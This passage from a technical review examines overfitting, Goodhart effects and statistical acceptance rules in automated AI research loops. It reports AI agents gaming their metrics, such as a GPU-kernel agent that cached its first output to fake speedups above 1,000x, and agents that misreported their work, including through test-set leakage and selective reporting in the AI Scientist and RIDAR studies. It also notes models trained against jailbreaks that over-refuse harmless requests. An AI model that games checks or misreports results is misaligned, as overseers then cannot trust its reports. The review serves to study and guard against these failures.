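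Yet GEPA's real gains were no better with 256 items than with 16, even when Hu and Tang increased the budget to 2,250 evaluations. Each program needed fewer evaluations with the smaller set, so GEPA collected 91 programs instead of 9. MIPROv2, another optimizer, proposed about the same number of instructions with either set, and the larger set raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points. A reasonable choice can therefore come with a badly inflated score, but nobody can tell from that score how much the system has improved.

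### A search that improved only its own score

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, report a purer case of overfitting. They were building a faster benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Running every task is expensive, so they wanted a small set that would predict an agent's score on the full benchmark.

In one experiment, they gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 tasks and asked it to invent a better way to make these predictions. Each method had to pick 32 tasks and predict a model's overall score from its results on them. To validate a method, the researchers fitted it to five models, measured its error on the sixth, and repeated this for all six. The agent saw only the resulting validation error and could then revise its method. A seventh model, which the agent never saw, served as the audit.

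Across 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, which looks nearly perfect, but the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00 points.

The goal was to predict the scores of new models, and the dataset had only six models to learn from, despite its 107 tasks. The agent could change both the tasks used and the prediction formula, which gave it more than enough freedom to fit six numbers. It also had the results of all six models, so it could design methods around the same data that validation held out in turn. A single audit model can't show how large the error would be in general, but almost none of the 2.42-point improvement carried over to this one.

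### Validation and test results in FML-bench

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *FML-bench*. They ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning problems, including privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. The agents all used the language model GPT-5.4, and each had three attempts per problem, with 100 experiments per attempt. The agents saw only validation results. At the end, the benchmark software tested the code with the best validation result once on separate data.

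Zou and colleagues express improvements as a share of the metric's range, so raising accuracy from 50% to 60% counts as 0.10. Mean test improvements ranged from 0.132 to 0.193 across the agents. The mean absolute difference between validation and test improvements ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, or 13 to 30% of the mean test improvement, depending on the agent.

These figures ignore direction, so they include cases where the test result was better than the validation result. The average overstatement can't exceed the average absolute difference, so it is at most 0.045 for any of the agents. It could be much smaller, because chance differences between the two datasets and random variation in training also contribute to the absolute difference. In some problems, the test data is deliberately of a different kind, which can widen the gap without any overfitting.

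The gap matters more where improvements are hard to find. Zou and colleagues divided the problems by how easily the agents made progress on them. On the nine harder problems, their version of autoresearch improved test performance by only 0.035 on average, and its mean gap was 0.023, about two thirds of that improvement. It placed first on the easier problems but sixth of seven on the harder ones (Zou and colleagues designed the seventh agent themselves). They attribute the drop to greedy acceptance, which discards changes that might have led to something better later. Lock-in could have contributed, since one lucky score would also lead the agent to discard such changes.

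### Information and sample size

These results fit together once two quantities are known: how much information about the selection set reaches the final system, and how many independent items the set contains. A standard result from the theory of adaptive data analysis connects them. If the final system depends on the selection set only through b bits of information, and each item's score lies between 0 and 1, then the average inflation is at most

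√( b · ln 2 / 2n )

One bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question. In each generation, Hu and Tang's loop can accept one of four candidates or keep the incumbent, so it has at most five options. Recording that choice takes at most about 2.3 bits, or about 46 bits over 20 generations. The table shows the largest possible average inflation, in percentage points.

| Information used | 16 items | 256 items | 5,000 items |
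|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 bits | 46.5 | 11.6 | 2.6 |
| 46 bits | 100 | 25.1 | 5.7 |

These are upper limits, and Hu and Tang's loops stayed well below them. But a few lucky choices can inflate a score by 13 to 20 points when there are 16 items, and only slightly when there are 5,000. Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 items in every dataset, and their explorers found improvements large enough to describe in a few words. The experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues had closer to six independent examples than 107.

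The formula also explains why the random-label attack works so well. The attack collects one bit from each submission, and on 5,000 items a thousand bits raise the ceiling to 26 points, of which the vote reaches 10 points. An ordinary agent receives as many scores but uses most of them only to reject ideas, so much less of the information ends up in the final system.

An agent that can read the labels has no such limit. Its code can store one bit for every yes-or-no item, so b grows as fast as n and a larger set gives no protection. This happened when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples. AIRA2's agents never saw the labels they were scored on, which may be why they overfitted so little.

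Information can also pass from one run to the next. If a loop runs every night on the same selection set and starts from the previous night's code and notes, the bound has to count every experiment that influenced the current system. A limit of 50 experiments and seven improvements per night therefore gives no guarantee about the system after a month.

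## When the metric differs from the research goal

An audit set can't expose a difference between the metric and the goal, because its items share that difference. *LeakBench* (2026), for example, tests agents that choose input variables for models that predict hospital patients' outcomes. The agents picked variables that raised the score, including the length of the hospital stay, which isn't known until the patient leaves. On data from several hospitals, one agent's model scored 0.28 with variables that would not be available in time for the prediction and 0.14 without them (on a 0-to-1 measure of how well a model picks out uncommon cases). New patient records from the same hospitals would contain the same variables, so an audit set of any size would confirm the 0.28.

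Researchers call this *leakage*, but they also use the word when validation examples get into the training data, a problem that fresh data does solve. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that added 80 training examples and raised its validation accuracy from 71.67% to 75.00%. Eight of the 80 were altered copies of validation records, and new test items without copies in the training data would remove that advantage. The gain may also have been only two more correct answers, since 43 and 45 out of 60 give those percentages.

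### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind this collapse: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In **regressional Goodhart**, the metric is the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also favors large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In architecture search, scores from short training runs have this kind of error.

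This is the winner's curse with a different source of error. Suppose the candidates' gaps between metric and goal average zero, have a standard deviation of g and are independent of their true effects on the goal, whose spread is s. The share of the winner's measured lead that is real progress toward the goal is then

s² / (s² + g² + e²)

More test items reduce e but leave g unchanged. In the earlier example, with a hundred candidates, 1,600 items and s at 1 point, suppose g is also 1 point. The winner then appears 4.1 points better than the incumbent. A very large audit set would correct this estimate to 3.1 points, but the gain on the research goal is only 1.5 points.

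*Embedded Agency* suggests Bayesian reasoning as the remedy, which here means shrinking each score toward the average. But a research loop cannot use its own log to estimate how much to shrink. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured effects leaves s² + g², which combines the variance of the true effects on the goal with the variance of the gap between metric and goal. Separating the two requires measuring some candidates on the goal itself.

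In **extremal** Goodhart effects, the metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. A language model that refuses more harmful requests is usually safer, but not if it refuses nearly everything. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On one benchmark, the training methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 95% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while those that passed closed 43%. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

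In **causal** Goodhart, the metric and the goal are correlated because something else affects both, so raising the metric directly does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate an answer, may learn to favor length. If it does, selecting by its scores produces longer answers that are no better.

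In the **adversarial** case, an agent acts on the metric itself. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because the models of 2022 were not capable enough. By 2026 it was a practical problem. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents to speed up GPU programs. The test software placed its inputs at the same memory addresses on every repetition, so an agent wrote a program that stored its first output and returned it each time. The answers passed the correctness checks, and the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000x. The genuine final version was 93 times as fast as the reference code. A bug in the scoring code can produce an equally false gain even when no agent is looking for one.

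### Selection pressure and the tail of the error

The damage from these effects depends on how strongly a search selects. Researchers often measure the strength of selection with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the distribution of selected candidates with the distribution before selection. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

For a search that draws N independent candidates and keeps the best, the divergence depends only on N. Let u be the share of all possible candidates that score below a given one. Before selection, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of N, it has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density among winners, which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/N, so

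selection pressure = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Choosing the best of ten applies 1.4 nats, and choosing the best of a hundred applies 3.6.

Loops that build on their own winners can apply much more selection pressure than a single round of selection. If a loop replaces its incumbent with the best of four proposals in each of 20 rounds, it applies 0.64 nats per round, or up to 12.7 nats in total, with only 80 candidates. A single round would need about 900,000 candidates to reach the same total.

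Gao and colleagues measured what happens to the goal as selection pressure rises. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, which served as the goal, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it, which served as metrics. They then selected answers by the metric. With d for the square root of the selection pressure, the gain on the goal was approximately

gain = d · (α − β·d)

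Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly that rate declines. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, even though the metric keeps rising. If true effects and errors were normally distributed and independent, regressional error alone would not explain the fall, because the winner's true effect would never decline as candidates were added.

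In later theory, the difference depends on the *tail* of the error's distribution, or how quickly large errors become rare. With normally distributed errors, an extreme score usually combines a fairly large true effect with a fairly large error, because that combination is much more likely than one enormous error, so selecting harder still yields real gains. With a heavy tail, enormous errors are common enough to account for nearly all the extreme scores, and the candidates with them are otherwise ordinary.

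The table compares two simple cases in which true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. In the first, errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. In the second, 999 of every 1,000 candidates have no error, and the remaining one exploits a flaw that adds a bonus to its score. These bonuses are larger than any real effect and vary so widely among the exploiting candidates that the one with the largest bonus wins regardless of true effects.

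| Candidates | Selection pressure (nats) | True gain, normal errors | True gain, rare flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

In searches of up to a hundred candidates, the metric with rare flaws is better. A pilot search of a hundred would miss the flaw 90% of the time, so its results would be little help in predicting the outcome of a search a hundred times as long.

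El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. A 2025 paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drops the assumption that this discrepancy is independent of the goal. The table's last row corresponds to the weak form. If exploiting the flaw also damaged the candidate, the result would be worse than no search.

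*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied the common practice of penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the error in the reward has a light tail, relaxing the penalty allows unlimited real improvement. If the tail is heavy, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than it was at the start.

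The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. That finding may not apply to research loops, where the candidates are programs that can interact with the scoring software. Errors such as a false 1,000-fold speedup make a tail heavy. Metrics with a maximum, such as accuracy, limit the size of the error but not necessarily the harm, because no legitimate candidate can beat one that reaches 100% by gaming the metric.

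### GPU kernels that win alone and fail together

Metrics can also fail because they score each part of a system separately. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) studied agents that write GPU kernels, small programs that carry out neural network operations. Five agents rewrote 132 kernels from 11 models, ranging from single operations to complete layers. A rewritten kernel counted as a win if its output was correct and it ran at least as fast, on average, as the version in production software.

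In these tests, each kernel ran alongside the standard versions of all the others. The agents produced 71 winning kernels for complete layers, but 26 of them failed the correctness check when run with the same agent's winning lower-level kernels. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 13 of 18 failed. Repeating the original tests would not have revealed the problem, because every kernel worked in the setting where it was scored.

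Oliaro and colleagues also installed each agent's winning kernels in the complete models, and only 22 of 110 installations ran correctly without changes. Of the kernels they removed for a known reason, 86% conflicted with the compiler or crashed on input sizes that the separate tests never used. After these removals, the models ran at most 1.25 times as fast as before, although four of the agents had averaged speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on individual kernels.

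Arithmetic explains part of that shrinkage. If an operation takes 20% of a model's running time, making it five times as fast speeds up the model by only 1.19 times. The arithmetic does not explain why the agents changed places. Anthropic's Claude Code matched or beat an agent called KDA at every level of the separate tests, but in complete models KDA scored 1.11 and Claude Code 0.35, on a measure that combines speed, correctness and the range of models that worked. Their speedups were similar, but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only six. Both agents use the same Claude model, but KDA adds planning and review steps.

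The agents produced 80 correct winning layers instead of 45 when they wrote their higher-level kernels on top of their finished lower-level ones. Autoresearch already builds in order like this, because it tests each change on an incumbent that contains the earlier ones, but a swarm of agents that search separately and merge their discoveries does not.

### Leakage and selective reporting

An agent that designs its own evaluation can make the metric differ from the research goal without trying to cheat. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built forecasting models from data divided into successive periods. Each forecast covered 20 days, so neighboring periods overlapped. Agents that held out random periods for validation therefore tested their models on data very similar to the training data. In 26 of 28 such runs, the agent overestimated its final score by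 more than 0.2. When the instructions required a gap between training and validation periods, no overestimate exceeded 0.049.

More capable models made this mistake less often. Anthropic's Sonnet model held out random periods in 18 of 35 runs, Opus in five and Fable in none. Some of the Opus and Fable agents noticed the overlap and chose a better split themselves.

Leakage raises some scores more than others. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), one kind of leakage added 9.8 points on one dataset and almost nothing on another, where the score without leakage was already close to perfect. But a search that keeps the highest scores will favor leakage wherever it raises them. In *LeakBench*, the agents with the best apparent scores were the ones that failed the leakage audit.

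*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested for such problems in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which both run experiments and write complete papers. It used an invented task, classifying rows of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not rely on remembered solutions.

To detect training on test data, one study secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limits a system that has not trained on them to about 80% or 70% accuracy. It found no sign that either of the two systems it examined had trained on the test set. Some runs exceeded the limit, but in those runs the systems had tested on part of the data or on data they had generated themselves, and their papers did not always disclose this.

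Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah also offered the systems two equally valid metrics and made one of them look worse. Neither system deliberately reported the more flattering metric, but their choices were arbitrary and could depend on the order in which the instructions listed the metrics. The AI Scientist v2 chose 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five levels when it could see the best previous scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't.

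The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which results to report. The researchers took five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Both systems then favored experiments with high test scores and poor validation results. This uses the test set for selection, so the published score is subject to the winner's curse. Fresh data would correct that score but would not reveal an undisclosed change of dataset or metric.

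Those systems used older models, but newer agents also misreport their work. *RIDAR* (2026), a study of research integrity in autonomous agents, classified 1,541 of its 3,964 findings as manipulated reporting. In one case, an agent checked how consistently its selection procedure chose each of three image models. It chose one in 38 of 40 trials and the others in 25 and 22. The agent then added a fourth model without repeating the check, and reported that the core models had appeared in more than 90% of trials.

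### From a small experiment to a production model

Most automated research uses small experiments as a proxy for something larger. In the best-known test of whether the results carry over, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave nine Claude agents the task of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

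The agents worked on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000 of computing and model use. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is a selection score and is probably somewhat inflated.

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics and computer code, changing the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The code score is still about twice what most earlier methods achieved. The other method worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

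The production test used a third method, which had scored 0.78 in the original search. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues report no production test of the method that scored 0.97. They suspect they adapted the third method badly, since they tried only one way of extracting the model's own preferences. With only one attempt, they can't tell whether the method or the adaptation was at fault.

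### Several metrics, hidden tests and the target setting

In the later study by Chen and colleagues, also from Anthropic, agents searched for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models. Each search used three to five scores, from different benchmarks or different parts of the same one. For each score, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that left even one score unimproved received a total of zero.

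In another experiment, a team of agents optimized a single benchmark for resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks it had not optimized, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. When agents optimized several scores instead, the top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for each of the ten behaviors. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

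Chen and colleagues also tested whether higher scores still meant better behavior. For two of the behaviors, they ranked the methods by score and audited four from each ranking with Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to provoke bad behavior from another. A judge model rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

| Method audited | Deception | Following hidden instructions |
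|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The difference between the middle method and the winner on deception is within the margin of error, and four methods per behavior are too few to tell whether progress stopped or only slowed. But the design is useful in any research loop because it tests some ordinary candidates as well as the winner, and testing the winner alone cannot show how closely the metric follows the goal.

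Additional metrics protect only the abilities they measure, and only against drops large enough to detect. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged general abilities, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, they could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The reported method passed this check on all ten behaviors, even though its instruction-following score fell on every one, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any single drop could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain a drop on all ten.

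A hidden test can have the same weakness as the selection set. Wen and colleagues scored their agents partly on data from other sources or with harder problems. On mathematics, the agents discovered that the most common answer to a problem is often right, a shortcut that avoids the research question. The shortcut also worked on the harder problems, so the hidden data did not reveal it. A different test is also not always more representative. In the financial study, 96% of valid runs scored below zero on a practice period, but 98% scored above zero in all four rounds that counted.

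Testing in the target setting is the most direct remedy, but it stops being an independent check once a search selects on it. In Chen and colleagues' last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts reached 65% on a safety score from Petri, close to the released model's 72%. But this time the search had selected on Petri itself. The result shows that an agent can raise this metric on a production-grade model, but measuring how much safer the model became would require a different test.

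## Rules for deciding whether to keep a change

A good acceptance rule can stop a loop from keeping changes that only scored better by chance, but no rule can correct a metric that measures the wrong thing. The designer has to balance the risk of keeping a change that doesn't help against the risk of rejecting one that does.

Greedy acceptance is still common. The loop in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) keeps any experiment that beats the current best result and reverts the rest. The simplest alternative is to require improvement by a fixed margin. *AutoLR* (2026), a research loop for recommender systems, keeps a change only if its score in a single run improves by more than a set margin, and stores near misses without adopting them. It can also raise the margin when scores are noisy, but this option was off in the audited configuration.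 A margin chosen without measuring the noise may be much too low or needlessly high.

### Paired tests and separate confirmation

A *McNemar test* uses only the items on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree. An item is a win if only the candidate gets it right and a loss if only the incumbent does. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each of these items has at most a 50% chance of being a win. The test calculates the probability of getting at least as many wins as observed if that chance were exactly 50%, and the loop keeps the change if this probability is at most 5%.

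A candidate with five wins and no losses passes, because the probability of that result by chance is (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. With ten disagreements, nine wins are enough to pass (1.1%), but eight narrowly fail (5.5%). In the earlier worked example, where the two systems disagree on ten of 100 items, a candidate must therefore score at least 8 points higher to pass.

The 5% applies to a single candidate. If a loop picks the best of four useless candidates and tests it on the same items, the chance of a false acceptance can rise to about 19%. *Select-then-confirm* avoids this by splitting the selection set in two. The loop picks the best candidate on one half and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other, so luck on the first half doesn't help it pass the second. But a useless candidate can still pass almost half the time, and each half is small. If two systems disagree on 10% of questions,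 they will agree on every item in a half of eight 43% of the time, and the loop will then reject the candidate even if it is better than the incumbent.

### The Bayes threshold

Neither rule considers how often changes help. If most proposals are harmful, a small measured gain is probably luck, and the loop should require more. Suppose true effects are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measurement error is independent with variance e². For a candidate with measured gain x, the expected true effect is

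μ + (x − μ) · s² / (s² + e²)

Keeping the change is worthwhile on average if this is positive, which means

x − μ > −μ · (s² + e²) / s²

and therefore

x > −μ · e² / s²

In the worked example, e² was 10 with 100 items. If the average change lowers performance by 1 point (μ = −1) and s is 1 point, the threshold is 1 × 10 / 1 = 10 points. Only about one candidate in 2,200 would show a measured gain that large, so the loop should keep almost no changes. With 1,600 items, the threshold falls to 0.6 points and about one candidate in ten passes.

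The McNemar test adapts less well to the number of items. Its required gain falls only from 8 points with 100 items to 1.4 with 1,600, so it is too lenient at the smaller size and too strict at the larger. The Bayes threshold doesn't depend on the number of candidates. If μ is zero, that threshold is also zero, and greedy acceptance is the best rule.

The formula requires μ and s, which are hard to know. Hu and Tang estimated them from pilot runs in which they also scored every candidate on a large separate set. The formula also covers only the next step, so it leaves out how a change affects later proposals.

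### Tests that allow early stopping

An ordinary McNemar test is valid only if the loop fixes the number of items in advance. Testing in batches and stopping once the result looks clear would save compute, but each extra look raises the chance that a change passes because of noise.

Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, simulated repeated checking in a loop that improves robot-control policies. Checking a McNemar test after every 100 trials, up to 1,200, produced false acceptances 16% of the time instead of 5%. Two tests designed for repeated checking kept false acceptances below 1%. When the candidate's success rate was truly 8 percentage points higher, one test detected the improvement in 61% of simulations, using 920 trials on average, and the other detected it in 86%, using 700.

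Another test of this kind appeared in June 2026. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes it as a betting game:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Give both systems the next item. If both are right or both are wrong, skip it.
3. If only the candidate is right, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, halve it.
4. Keep the change as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the items run out first, reject it.

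If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is at best fair, because a stake of 1 is no more likely to become 1.5 than 0.5. A player who starts with 1 then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, since with a higher chance they could make an average profit by stopping there. The probability of a false acceptance is therefore at most 5%, however often the loop checks the stake.

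Seven straight wins raise the stake to 17.1 and eight raise it to 25.6, so a candidate needs at least eight wins. One loss raises the requirement to ten wins, and two losses raise it to eleven.

Sixteen items are therefore almost never enough, because eight wins out of 16 is a measured gain of 50 percentage points. Even a candidate that corrects a fifth of all answers and makes none wrong would get eight wins less than 1% of the time.

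Testing more items doesn't always help, because the bet is large. If the candidate is better but wins fewer than 63% of the disagreements, the stake tends to shrink. When the systems disagree on 10% of items, this happens with any true gain below about 2.6 points. Smaller bets would detect such gains more reliably but would take more wins to bring the stake to 20.

### What PACE guarantees

PACE's 5% limit on the chance of keeping a useless candidate applies to one candidate, fixed before the test and scored on fresh items. ZayxShawn states that the limit doesn't extend to a whole run. A loop that tests 80 useless candidates could keep four of them on average, even if it scores each one on fresh items.

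Reusing items weakens the guarantee further. PACE's experiments used the same 40 questions in every round, which allows adaptive overfitting. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question.

A test that counts items also can't detect luck in training. In Yu's simulations, when random variation affected one system as a whole, a betting test like PACE's falsely accepted changes 12 to 50% of the time. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that showing one training procedure is better than another takes fresh training runs, because fresh items can only show that one trained model is better than another.

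### PACE's results

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models, mainly with grade-school math problems. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit to the Qwen model's prompt. In the controlled experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so each run offered one large real improvement among many doubtful ones. ZayxShawn used a separate set of 120 questions to determine which accepted changes had really helped.

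Greedy acceptance kept an average of three or more changes per run. Of these, 42% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 3-billion-parameter model were false commits, changes that brought no improvement on the 120 questions. PACE kept only the real improvement in all five runs with each model and used about 18% fewer evaluations.

PACE and greedy acceptance both raised the smaller model's accuracy by 57 points. The larger model gained 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, but the greedy runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items matched PACE's accuracy for both models, so the controlled experiment supports requiring evidence before accepting a change more than it supports testing by betting.

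In a second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models sampled their answers at random. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false. The weakest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE kept less than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same.

### Hu and Tang's comparison over whole runs

Hu and Tang's main study, whose hypotheses they wrote down in advance, also compared acceptance rules. The table shows each rule's average true gain over the starting instruction, in percentage points, with 16 selection items. The Bayes rule used estimates from pilot runs.

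| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar, 5% | Select-then-confirm | Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No rule reliably beat greedy acceptance. On TREC, the McNemar test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below it. Over all 32 pairs of runs, the Bayes rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. The Bayes rule did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single pilot run.

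This comparison did not include PACE, but in earlier, exploratory runs, Hu and Tang tried a similar betting test that adjusted its bets. With 16 items, the test kept no changes in any of 12 runs. With 64 items, it gained 16.0 points on TREC with the smaller model, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance.

They also tested the rules, including PACE itself, on isolated decisions with fresh items. The table gives the average true gain per decision, in percentage points. (The Bayes row leaves out GSM8K, which had no second run to serve as a pilot.)

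| Rule | 16 items | 64 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| McNemar, 5% | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| PACE | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Select-then-confirm | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Bayes | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

With 16 items, greedy decisions lowered accuracy on average. Every other rule avoided this, mostly by keeping fewer changes. With 128 items, the rules differed little. Always making the best choice would have gained 1.4 to 1.6 points per decision, so even the Bayes rule missed most of the available improvement.

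### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree that greedy acceptance makes many mistakes. In Hu and Tang's planned runs with 16 items, 19 of the 69 changes it kept (28%) were harmful. The McNemar test kept only three changes in 32 runs, none of them harmful. The studies differ on how much a loop loses by rejecting nearly every change.

Almost all of the gain in PACE's controlled experiment came from one change. An improvement of 57 percentage points on 40 questions means about 23 more wins than losses, which any reasonable test would detect. When ZayxShawn planted a weaker handicap, worth 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them and greedy acceptance recovered all 18, although 17% of the changes greedy acceptance kept were harmful.

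On TREC, progress came in smaller steps. Greedy runs with 16 items kept two or three changes, each adding about 5 or 6 points. A true gain of that size is about one extra correct answer out of 16, while the McNemar test requires at least five wins. The test therefore rejected most of the changes that produced the greedy loop's progress. On Banking77 there was little to gain, so rejecting every change did no harm, as in PACE's second experiment.

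Reusing items may also have affected the two studies differently. Hu and Tang's loops scored each instruction once per item and stored the result, so lock-in could have made greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, leaving less room for another rule to improve on it. In their small test that drew new items in every generation, greedy acceptance kept twice as many changes, but its final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. The runs with new items also had fewer valid candidates, though. In PACE's second experiment, random sampling of answers may have weakened lock-in by changing an incumbent's score from one evaluation to the next.

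Yu's robot study also found that avoiding false acceptances can leave a loop with a worse system. Yu used measurements of eight successive versions of one policy to simulate several ways of choosing among them. The strictest rule, which required a 12-point gain, made only one false acceptance per thousand runs, but the policies it chose succeeded in 50.0% of trials on separate tasks. Random search reached 54.4%, and taking the last version reached 60.0%. Taking the last version had an advantage because this series happened to end with its best one, but that can't explain why the strictest rule did worse than random search.

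### Limiting errors over many tests

Guaranteeing an error rate for a whole run requires accounting for all of its tests together. One option is to limit the *familywise error rate*, the probability of keeping even one useless change, by dividing a total error allowance of, say, 5% among the tests. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* that later tests then have very little power, because their shares of the allowance approach zero.

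Wu and colleagues use this approach with fresh data for each confirmation. The k-th test has a significance level of 0.05 / (k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These levels never add up to more than 5%. In one of their examples, a test that detects a small gain 29% of the time at the 5% level detects it only 5% of the time at the level used for the tenth test.

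A demonstration on image classification compared models on 25,000 random draws from a pool of confirmation images. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, and the loop kept it. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development but had 401 wins and 405 losses, and the loop rejected it.

In their simulations of four artificial settings, this stricter rule cut the share of runs that kept any useless change from 3.4–4.0% with a plain 5% test to 0.15–0.20%, but the loops ended with worse systems and needed more evaluations. Nearly all of the avoided errors were changes with no effect, which do little direct damage.

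The other option is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted changes that are not real improvements. A few false acceptances are tolerable if many other accepted changes are real improvements. Online versions of this method let a loop accept or reject each change immediately, without knowing how many tests will follow. The loop starts with a small allowance for error, uses some of it on every test and regains some with each acceptance, so it can go on testing if it keeps finding improvements.

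*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) builds one such method, LORD, into an automated research system. In an example with a target false discovery rate of 5%, the first change must have a p-value (the probability of a result at least this good if the change does nothing) below 0.00027. After that change passes, the limit rises to 0.00247, so a second change with a p-value of 0.048 fails. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, the false discovery rate was about 1%, compared with 41% when every test used a fixed 5% level. The method assumes valid p-values. Sargsyan's design also gives each hypothesis its own validation data, which a long run would soon use up.

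ZayxShawn tried online false-discovery control and found it too cautious. In the controlled experiment, it missed the real improvement completely when the target was 1%. With 20 questions instead of 40, it captured only 41 of the 57 points. Small test sets make such misses likely. To meet Sargsyan's first limit, a McNemar test would need 12 wins without a loss instead of five, and PACE's betting game would need 21 instead of eight.

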